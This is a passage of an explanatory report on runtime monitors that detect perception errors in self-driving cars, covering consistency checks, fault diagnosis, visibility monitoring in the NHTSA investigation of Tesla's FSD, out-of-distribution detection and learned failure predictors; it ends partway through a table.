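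Uber reran the recorded sensor data on software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was Uber's own simulation. Because the new version also contained other changes, the result does not show how much the tracking change alone would have helped.

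Engineers can object that a definition is not much use if it changes with every update. A list of harmless errors would be valid only for one combination of tracker, planner and brakes, and engineers would have to recheck it whenever any of them changed. The safely approximate model avoids part of this problem because it covers every action, not just the one the planner chooses. It therefore still applies when the planner changes, but it treats many errors as unsafe that would never affect the car the engineers are building, so it demands much better perception than a definition fitted to one vehicle.

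### Judging danger without the true scene

Like most criticality scores, all these definitions require the true scene, which a monitor on the road does not have. Engineers can work around this by assuming the worst and calculating in advance all the positions and speeds from which two road users could collide if both tried to. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever another road user's position and speed are among them.

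*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind on 100 simulated scenarios with perception errors, 24 of which ended in a collision. The method raised an alarm in 23 of those 24, but also in 71 of the other 76. People in traffic often pass close enough to hit each other deliberately, so a monitor that assumes they will try to raises an alarm almost all the time.

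Engineers can also do the comparison in a simulator before the car goes on the road. They know the true scene there, so they can insert errors, see which patterns of error cause collisions and program the monitor to look for them. The results depend on how realistic the simulated behaviour is. In the simulator that Antonante and colleagues used, for example, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car.

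Engineers also have to simulate what happens after the error, because the planner's first decision is a poor guide to the outcome. Pham Cong and Luong examined 70 cases in which a change in perception affected a planner's safety over the next eight seconds. In only 57% of them did the first decision and the eventual outcome both get better or both get worse. The margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

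Antonante and colleagues propose a learned predictor of risk instead. Their method starts when a separate fault detector finds a problem, such as an obstacle that the radar reports and the camera does not. The software then creates alternative versions of the scene that could be true, for example with the obstacle added. A neural network predicts how the other road users might move, and the software samples 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternatives. It gives each future a cost, which is higher when the car comes dangerously close to someone. The risk of the perception error is:

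risk = probability that *B* > *θ*, given that *A* ≤ *θ*

- *A* is the cost of a future in the perceived scene
- *B* is the cost of a future in an alternative scene
- *θ* (the Greek letter theta) is a limit that nearly all futures in the perceived scene stay below, such as 99% of them

A missing obstacle that is a parked car on a side street hardly changes the costs, so the risk is low. If the missing obstacle is a car about to cross the planned path, most of the alternative futures exceed the limit. If only 5% of them stay below it, the risk is at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 95%, ignoring sampling error. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk is above 90% with high confidence.

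In the same 100 scenarios, this method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 that ended in a collision and in 5 of the other 76. The first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, and the calculation took about 0.3 seconds. The method balanced detecting collisions against avoiding false alarms far better than the worst-case method did, which shows that a monitor can ignore many harmless errors if it has information about what the true scene might be.

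However, the experiment gave the monitor much of that knowledge. The researchers did not build the fault detector, and they made the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true one, with a typical position error of 0.2 metres. A real car would have to build the alternatives from its own sensor data. Antonante and colleagues also assume that at least one part of the perception system is correct. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, the fault detector may find no disagreement, in which case the monitor never calculates the risk of hitting the pedestrian.

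## Can consistency checks reveal errors without a definition?

The risk predictor that Antonante, Veer and colleagues propose starts only when a separate fault detector finds a problem. Such a detector can look for contradictions. If the radar reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty road there, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can establish this without a definition of an obstacle and without determining which report is right. It can also compare an object detector's current output with its earlier ones, or sensor readings with the world model's predictions. Cheng and colleagues note that comparisons over time and between sensors work on any perception software, whether or not it is machine-learned.

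### Comparing one frame with the next

A real pedestrian does not vanish from the middle of an image in a tenth of a second. A monitor can therefore apply the rule that an object reported with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, must still be there in the next frame. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, the rule is:

□ ∀*x* ((*P*(*x*) > 0.8 ∧ *M*(*x*)) → ○ ∃*y* (*y* = *x* ∧ *P*(*y*) > 0.7))

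- □ means "in every frame" and ○ means "in the next frame"
- ∀*x* means "for every reported object *x*" and ∃*y* means "there is a reported object *y*"
- ∧ means "and", and → means "if the first part is true, so is the second"
- *P* is the confidence score
- *M*(*x*) is true if *x* is away from the edges of the image
- *y* = *x* means that the tracker has given both the same identity number

If the detector reports a pedestrian in mid-frame with a confidence of 0.9 and then reports nothing there, its output breaks the rule and the monitor raises an alarm. The condition about the edges prevents alarms for objects that leave the camera's view. The monitor will still raise a false alarm when someone walks behind a parked van, and a tracker that gives the same person a new number will also break the rule.

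The two thresholds come from *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), a tool that checks such rules while a vehicle is running. Its version of the rule applies backwards in time, so an object with a confidence above 0.8 now must have had one above 0.7 in the previous frame. This catches a flickering object when it returns but misses one that disappears for good. Another of the tool's rules requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. A box 100 pixels wide could move 60 pixels sideways between frames but not 80.

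Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool in the CARLA simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. Each check took about half a millisecond with ten objects in view, which is fast enough for a moving car. They did not measure how many detector errors the checks caught.

Engineers needed new logics for these rules because older logics deal with a fixed set of signals, such as speed and altitude, while the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, from 2018, let rules refer to each object's class and confidence. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) added spatial relations. Its logic can express that objects must not "teleport", or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one point from the laser scanner.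 The second rule catches false detections. The reverse rule, that every cluster of laser points must lie inside a box, could catch missed objects, but the laser would then be acting as a simple detector itself.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also give a rule that a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it. The changing classifications in the Uber crash would have broken this rule 4.2 seconds before impact, if the tracker still treated the woman as one object. On a sequence from the KITTI dataset, a detector broke the rule by changing a cyclist's label to pedestrian within three frames. Engineers can relax the rule, for example by requiring the right class in only four frames out of five.

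These rules can also find mistakes in ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied theirs to the labels in public driving datasets and found inconsistencies. Their tool works on recordings. Checking the most general formulas can take too long, so they also identify a restricted set that a computer can check efficiently.

### Model assertions

Engineers can also write consistency rules as ordinary code. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, define a model assertion as a function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. Each of their assertions took at most 60 lines of code. They tested several on vehicle detectors, using night-time street video and the nuScenes driving dataset, then examined 50 random alarms from each assertion.

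| Assertion | What triggers an alarm | Alarms with a real detector error, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and soon returns | 48 |
| Appear | A vehicle appears only briefly | 44 |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| Agree | A box from the laser scanner matches no box from the camera | 49 |

In the other flicker and appear alarms, the mistake was in the software that matched vehicles between frames. Some of the errors had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes in the video, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

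The assertions were also useful for training. When a vehicle's detection flickers, software can estimate the missing box from the frames on either side and use it as a new label. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. The detector's mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without new human labels.

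Such high precision means that nearly every alarm marks a real error, but it does not measure how many errors raised no alarm. The checks also need frequent frames. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker assertion on nuScenes because its labelled frames are half a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. A correct alarm may also concern a harmless error, since a tracker can often keep following a vehicle through a single missed frame.

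### Which component is wrong?

When two components disagree, a monitor can't determine which one is correct. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) addresses this problem with a 1960s theory of computer processors that test one another. To guarantee that a monitor can identify *t* faulty modules, a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 modules, and each must be tested by at least *t* others. The pattern of tests between modules must also meet a condition.

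Suppose five modules form a ring and each tests the next. A working module always gives the right result, but a faulty module's result may be right or wrong. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5 reports a failure and modules 2, 3 and 4 report none. No other single fault produces this pattern. Now suppose module 5 reports that module 1 has failed, module 2 reports that module 3 has failed, and the other tests pass. The faulty modules could be 1 and 3, but they could also be 1 and 2, because a faulty module 2 might wrongly report a failure in module 3. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two.

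In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) extended the idea to unreliable tests. They use a diagnostic graph to connect each test to the failures that could affect its result. An algorithm then infers the likely failures from the test results.

They applied this to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. Apollo has separate camera, laser and radar detectors and a fusion module that combines their results. The monitor used 18 tests, three for each pair of these four outputs. The tests checked whether both outputs contained the same number of objects in the area both could cover, whether matching objects were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matching objects had the same class.

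The table compares four ways of interpreting the results on 165 test samples. The factor graph is a probability model that learns from recorded runs how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

| Method | Accuracy in identifying each failure | Accuracy in detecting whether anything has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Find the smallest set of failures that explains the results | 91.1% | 89.1% |
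| Blame the less reliable component in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame every component in each failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was the best at identifying failures, but only by less than one percentage point over a fixed ranking of the components by reliability. It was worse at detecting whether anything had failed, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. For a monitor that only has to decide whether to slow down, raising an alarm whenever any test fails would have worked better.

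Accuracy also overstates how well the factor graph performs, because most possible failures were absent most of the time. Antonante and colleagues report that 85% of the failures the graph identified were real, but that it found only 67% of those that occurred.

In a further simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The camera detector missed it but the radar detected it, and the monitor, which had no definition of a deer, raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs with different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

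But as the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the laser scanner's. The camera and laser detectors both missed it for a few metres, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped. The alarm started again when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that better tests could account for the fact that an obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared just because it left one sensor's view.

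The theoretical guarantees depend on when a test can pass despite a failure. If every test fails whenever one of the failures it covers is present, the Apollo monitor can identify any five simultaneous failures. If a test may pass when all the failures it covers are present, as happened with the deer, the number falls to three. If a test may pass when any of them is present, the number falls to zero. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build in practice.

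The factor graph has a related weakness. In the probability model that Antonante and colleagues recommend, each extra failure makes a test more likely to fail. Suppose a test compares a camera with a radar, and for each sensor it has a 90% chance of catching a miss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If only the camera misses an object, the model gives the test a 9.5% chance of passing (0.1 × 0.95). If both miss it, the chance falls to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But two sensors that miss the same object give matching reports, so the test would probably pass.

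### Comparing only what is close enough to matter

Detectors often disagree about a distant car or a roadside sign, and a vehicle that stopped for every such disagreement would be useless. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares detectors only inside a "Safe Zone" around the vehicle. Software calculates the zone from the vehicle's size, speed, steering angle and braking distance, so the zone grows as the vehicle speeds up.

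Within the zone, the monitor compares each object's class, distance and box size. The permitted differences come from an analysis of which errors could cause harm. In the full design, a majority of the perception models must confirm every object in the zone, and the system stops using a model that disagrees too much with the others. A separate monitor checks for unfamiliar scenes and can switch the car to simpler perception software without machine learning.

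Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the laser model reported no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping was a reasonable response to a box in the road, but the trial could not test the voting because it used two models, which cannot form a majority when they disagree. The trial also produced no error rates, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the simpler software. The zone should reduce needless alarms, but it is still unknown by how much.

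### Comparing the sensors with an expectation

Jha and colleagues propose another comparison, called predictive processing, in which the world model predicts what each sensor will report next and the software measures the difference between the prediction and the actual report. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its world model places a stationary pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A tenth of a second later, she should be 38.6 metres ahead. If the detector reports her at 38.5 metres, the software makes a small correction. If it reports her at 45 metres, or not at all, the error is large and needs an explanation.

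Jha and colleagues call a large error a surprise. It can come from a faulty sensor, a mistake in the world model or a real change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If only one sensor produces a surprise, the software can ignore that sensor for a few frames and rely on the others. If many sensors do, the world has probably changed and the model needs correcting.

A mismatch between the model's prediction and the detector's output can reveal an object that the detector doesn't recognise. If an overturned truck blocks the view of cars that were visible a moment ago, the detector stops reporting the cars although the model predicts that they should still be there. The software then has evidence of a problem even if the detector wasn't trained on overturned trucks. The same comparison can help to choose between explanations. For example, the model could predict one path for a cyclist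 moving with the traffic and another for a pedestrian crossing it, then keep whichever fits the next frame better.

The software can also use general knowledge to explain a surprise. In one of Jha and colleagues' examples, a detector correctly identifies a van on a motorway, then reports a bicycle as the car gets closer. The bicycle is painted on the back of the van. The software can reject the new label because the world model predicted a van and bicycles are not allowed on that motorway.

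Jha and colleagues identify a serious weakness in this proposal, which is still untested. Suppose a perception system is blind to red cars. The world model then contains no red cars and predicts none, so the prediction errors stay small until the vehicle hits one. They suggest looking for such blind spots before the vehicle goes on the road, by comparing the world model with the true scene over a few million miles of simulated driving. That comparison would again require ground truth, and it would find only the blind spots that the simulated scenes expose.

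### When every channel makes the same mistake

Comparing more channels seems to solve much of this problem. Suppose five sensors each interpret a scene correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The vote is right 99.1% of the time, so it makes less than a tenth as many errors as one sensor. But the calculation fails if the sensors share a blind spot, such as thick fog or a kind of pedestrian missing from all their training data. One cause can then make the primary system and its monitor fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

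In the table, each sensor is still right 90% of the time overall. All five fail in the shared blind spot, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Scenes in the shared blind spot | Majority is right | Majority errors per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 9 |
| 1% | 98.4% | 16 |
| 5% | 94.9% | 51 |
| 8% | 92.0% | 80 |

A single sensor makes 100 errors per 1,000 scenes. With an 8% blind spot, the four extra sensors prevent only 20 of those errors, compared with 91 if the errors were independent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because each one is right 90% of the time in every row.

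A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever the five sensors do not all agree. If each sensor only decides whether a pedestrian is present, sensors that are all wrong also agree, and the monitor misses the error. With independent errors, this would happen in only one scene in 100,000, but the monitor would raise an alarm in 41% of scenes. With a 5% blind spot, it would happen in about 5,000 scenes in 100,000. The monitor would also raise alarms in only about 23% of scenes, so engineers who judged it by how rarely it interrupted the car would think it had improved.

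Jha and colleagues see no reason to assume that several networks interpreting the same sensor's data are independent. They think independence is more plausible between different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, because these rely on different physical effects. But in the Apollo simulation, the camera and laser scanner detectors both missed the deer at the same time, even though they too use different kinds of sensor.

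If every channel misses a pedestrian in every frame, the outputs violate none of these rules. The temporal rule applies to "every reported object", and she is never reported. The detectors' outputs agree because none includes her, and the world model correctly predicts that they will continue to show an empty road.

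## Is it enough to check visibility and unfamiliar inputs?

A monitor can check whether the car is in conditions where engineers have tested the network and know it works well, rather than whether the network's output is wrong. For example, it may be able to detect fog even when it finds no contradictions between sensors. If the car is outside those conditions, it can slow down or hand over to the driver, whatever the network's output is.

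Some unsuitable conditions, such as darkness, fog, glare or a blocked lens, affect the whole image. Engineers can list these in advance and collect examples. Other inputs are unfamiliar in ways that nobody anticipated. An image of a pedestrian in a carnival costume on a clear day passes every check on brightness and contrast, but the pedestrian may look unlike anyone in the training images. To detect such inputs, a monitor needs a statistical measure of how much an image differs from the training data.

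### Fog, darkness and a blocked lens

An operational-design-domain monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in the conditions it was designed for. Some of these checks are simple. The average pixel value shows how dark an image is, and a patch that stays the same while the vehicle moves suggests dirt on the lens.

Fog is harder because its effect grows with distance. In even fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is:

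remaining contrast = e^(−*k* × *d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *k* is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 60 metres away keeps about 17% of her contrast.

Whether 17% is enough depends on the network, so engineers have to measure how far away the network reliably detects pedestrians in each density of fog. The monitor can then limit the car's speed so that the car can stop within that distance. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is about 86 km/h if the network reliably detects a standing pedestrian at 60 metres, and 58 km/h if it does so only at 30 metres. Slowing down is usually a milder response than an emergency stop, but the monitor has to detect the fog early enough.

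### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla has put a visibility monitor on millions of cars. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The system should recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and warn the driver in time to respond.

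NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 because of four crashes, and had identified nine by March 2026. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

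An alert just before impact is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs about 106 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 3.8 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. A driver who has been relying on FSD may take longer to react.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the update would probably not have changed the other six.

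On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA said the available data raised concerns about the system both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. The agency is also examining six more incidents.

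The nine crashes show that some hazard remains despite the monitor, but not how much. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more. The public documents do not show how often the system warned drivers in time or how often it raised false alarms. Without those numbers, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can calculate the monitor's safety gain or how much it reduces availability.

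NHTSA asked for many of them on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, including:

- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage
- which visibility conditions it cannot recognise
- how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

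In another request, NHTSA asks for the classification thresholds of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with their counts of correct and incorrect results and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. If they are trained classifiers, as the request implies, then Tesla is partly using one learned vision system to check another. The agency also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real problems.

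The letter's definition of reduced visibility shows why this check is hard to separate from perception. It covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system "from properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Whether light haze counts depends on whether FSD still classifies objects properly in it. Engineers can test that on labelled recordings, but on the road the monitor has to infer it from the haze.

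Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the nine crashes and the changes to the system. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and had not published Tesla's answers. They may never become public in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier answer has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

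Tesla says FSD copes well with these conditions. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

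NHTSA has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch dangers that cameras miss. But the document's contents are not public, and a title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

### Scoring an unfamiliar image

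Glare, fog and dust are known problems, so engineers can collect examples of them. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to work without such examples. The monitor scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, uses this method in its "safety cage". The cage contains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The list is too short to describe every possible image exactly, so during training the autoencoder learns to use it for patterns common in the training images, such as the outline of a standing person.

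When SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian, the software cuts out that part of the image and passes it to the autoencoder. It then compares the original with the rebuilt version:

score = sum of (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² ÷ *n*

- *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i* in the original
- *y*ᵢ is its value in the rebuilt image
- *n* is the number of pixel values

For example, suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is about 0.001. If it returns 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the score is about 0.023. With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor would accept the first result and reject the second.

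If engineers set the threshold so that 99% of familiar images pass, a monitor that checked ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through. The score can also be misleading, because an autoencoder may rebuild a plain, smooth object quite well even if nothing like it was in the training data.

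In SMIRK, the car does not brake for a detection that the cage rejects. This makes sense if the detector has mistaken a traffic cone for a person, since the developers wanted to avoid ghost braking. But none of the pedestrians in SMIRK's training data used a wheelchair, so even if the detector correctly identified a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, the cage might reject the detection as unfamiliar and the car would not brake. The cage also cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, because there is no box for it to check.

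Other methods score the whole image or the network's internal values, so they do not need a bounding box and can raise an alarm even when the detector reports nothing. However, they still measure unfamiliarity rather than error.

### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar successes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) propose in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors be judged by whether they reject wrong outputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. They argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong target because a network can fail on an image much like its training data and succeed on one that is quite different.

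The table shows an invented example with 1,000 images and a monitor that recognises every unfamiliar image without a single mistake.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, no alarm | 870 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar image, alarm | 60 | 40 |

This monitor detects out-of-distribution inputs perfectly, but as a safety monitor it misses 30 of the 70 errors, and 60 of its 100 alarms are needless.

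Suppose a second monitor raises 70 alarms, 45 on unfamiliar images and 25 on familiar ones. It misses more than half of the unfamiliar images, so it scores much worse on an ordinary out-of-distribution test. But if 55 of its alarms are on wrong outputs, it catches 15 more errors than the perfect detector and raises only 15 needless alarms.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in experiments with image classifiers on widely used datasets. Very good results at detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that did best on that task was not always the best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improved when engineers removed the training images that the network got wrong. Otherwise, the monitor learns to treat those images as normal, acceptable input.

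Vision systems for vehicles can fail on familiar kinds of images and be right on blurred ones. SMIRK often missed pedestrians at the edge of the image, even though the test images came from the same simulator as its training images. Dario and colleagues' runway detector was right on more than half of the blurred images that a monitor rejected.

The choice of test can hide the difference between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors. When Cheng and colleagues showed images of clothing to their digit-reading network, every answer was wrong, so the two tasks were the same. If the image shows a pedestrian in light snow, however, "pedestrian" is still the right answer, and a network may well give it.

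Stopping even then can be reasonable, because engineers can estimate the error rate from tests for familiar images but not for a kind of image they have never tested. The network may be right about a pedestrian in a carnival costume, but nobody has evidence that it usually would be. An engineer who has to show that the car is safe could accept the 60 needless alarms in the table so that the car relies on the network only where tests support it. This would not catch the 30 errors on familiar images, though a monitor trained on the detector's own errors might catch some of them.

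### Can software learn to recognise anything unfamiliar?

A monitor trained only on familiar images has to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in principle. They consider inputs from classes absent from training, such as an animal shown to a network trained only on vehicles. Roughly, they call the task learnable if a learning algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the best detector available to it, whatever unfamiliar data later appears within the range considered.

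Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable in several broad cases, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose the training images show only pedestrians, and the unfamiliar class is shop mannequins. Some blurred figures could be either. The monitor should accept them in a city where nearly all such figures are pedestrians, but reject them in a city where nearly all are mannequins. The training images of pedestrians can be identical in both cities, so an algorithm that learns only from those images cannot make the best choice in both.

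Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detecting the unfamiliar ones can still be unlearnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the type of model has limited flexibility, as a network of fixed size does. The training images cover only part of the familiar region, and the algorithm has no information about where an unfamiliar class will begin.

Fang and colleagues also prove that the task can be learnable under narrower assumptions, for example if there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, and the model is flexible enough. Digital images form a finite set, but the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits. The theorem therefore does not show that engineers can collect enough training images for a car.

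The impossibility results rule out a general guarantee for out-of-distribution detectors, but a detector can still work well on the unfamiliar objects that a particular car meets. The results do not apply directly to a fog monitor, because fog does not add a new class of object and engineers can train the monitor on both foggy and clear images. Tesla could have collected examples of glare and dust in the same way, so the results do not explain why its system missed them.

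### How much risk can such a monitor remove?

Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 of them in conditions that engineers have tested. Its detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in those conditions and one in ten elsewhere. The monitor raises no alarms in the tested conditions and raises an alarm for 95% of the other 1,000 pedestrians. The table is based on the assumption that the remaining 5% are as easy to detect as the 95%.

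| Monitor | Misses in tested conditions | Misses elsewhere without an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Catches 95% of untested conditions | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Catches all untested conditions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The imperfect monitor deals with 95 of the 109 misses if its alarms come early enough and the recovery action works. It also interrupts the car for 855 pedestrians whom the detector would have found. Both numbers would be smaller if the car drove in untested conditions less often.

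When the monitor raises no alarm, engineers can apply the error rate from their tests to the car's present conditions, as long as the tests were representative and the monitor rarely overlooks a change. They still cannot tell whether the detector has found the pedestrian in front of the car. Even a monitor that measured visibility and unfamiliarity perfectly would not catch the nine misses in clear, familiar scenes.

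## Can a monitor learn to predict missed objects?

Engineers can run a detector on labelled images to collect thousands of its mistakes, then train a second model, the monitor, to predict when the detector will make more. Some of these mistakes happen in clear, familiar scenes, where checks for poor visibility or unfamiliar conditions raise no alarm. On the road, the monitor estimates whether the detector has just missed something, without having to locate the missed object.

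### Why not use the detector's confidence?

A missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no confidence score, and the scores of other objects may reveal little about her.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced misses to the part of the detector that caused them. They tested two well-known detectors on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes about 1,000 regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, missed 29% of the objects. RetinaNet, which instead classifies a dense grid of more than 160,000 boxes, missed 33%. The table shows the causes of these misses.

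| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector took every fitting box for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The detector gave the object the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box with a higher score replaced a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| The detector moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |

In the first row, there is no score for a monitor to check. In the second, the detector discarded the object's boxes because they all scored below the threshold of 0.3. A monitor could examine discarded boxes, but many of them contain only background.

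The remaining scores can even be misleading. *TRIM* tested a monitor that treated a frame as risky when its highest confidence score was low, and the monitor did worse than chance. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score.

### Training on the detector's mistakes

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) sets out a clear recipe for a learned monitor:

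1. Train the detector on one set of labelled images, then freeze it so that it no longer changes.
2. Run it on a second set and mark each image as an error if the detector missed an object.
3. Train the monitor to predict these marks, and test it on a third set.

The second set should be new to the detector, because a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it has already learned from.

Keser and Knoll's monitor combines internal values, called activations, from four depths of the detector's network. It has 1.8 million parameters (learned numbers) and runs in less than a millisecond.

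The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen error-free one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Faster R-CNN, the monitor scored 0.84 on the KITTI driving dataset and 0.72 on the larger and more varied BDD100K. A model trained only on the detector's confidence scores reached 0.74 and 0.70. Confidence scores are therefore more useful to a trained model than the single highest score suggests, but a model that relies on them still fails to detect many misses.

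An earlier method from the University of York trains the monitor on artificially degraded images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, began with 4,110 images of speed-limit signs and a network that read 98% of them correctly. They added five levels of haze and five of blur in every combination, which gave 25 versions of the dataset, and measured the network's accuracy on each:

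- at 70% or more, the car may drive normally (15 versions)
- between 40% and 70%, it must limit its speed (7 versions)
- below 40%, it must stop or hand over to a person (3 versions)

They then trained a second network to predict, from a single image, which of these three groups it came from. It was right 92% of the time, while always answering "drive normally" would have been right 60%. The test was fairly easy, because the same sign could appear in the training images with one amount of blur and in the test images with another.

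This monitor predicts whether conditions are bad for the sign reader, not whether the sign reader has misread a particular sign. Every image in a version gets the same label, so a misread sign in light haze is still labelled safe. With the 70% limit, the sign reader could misread three signs in ten while the monitor correctly reported normal conditions.

### The labels define "unsafe"

Engineers can train a monitor without writing a definition of a pedestrian, but they still have to decide which images to label as errors. The table compares the definitions of an error used to train four monitors.

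| Monitor | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| Vardal and colleagues | Conditions in which the network's accuracy is below a chosen limit |
| Keser and Knoll | Any missed person or vehicle in the image |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | Any missed person in the image |
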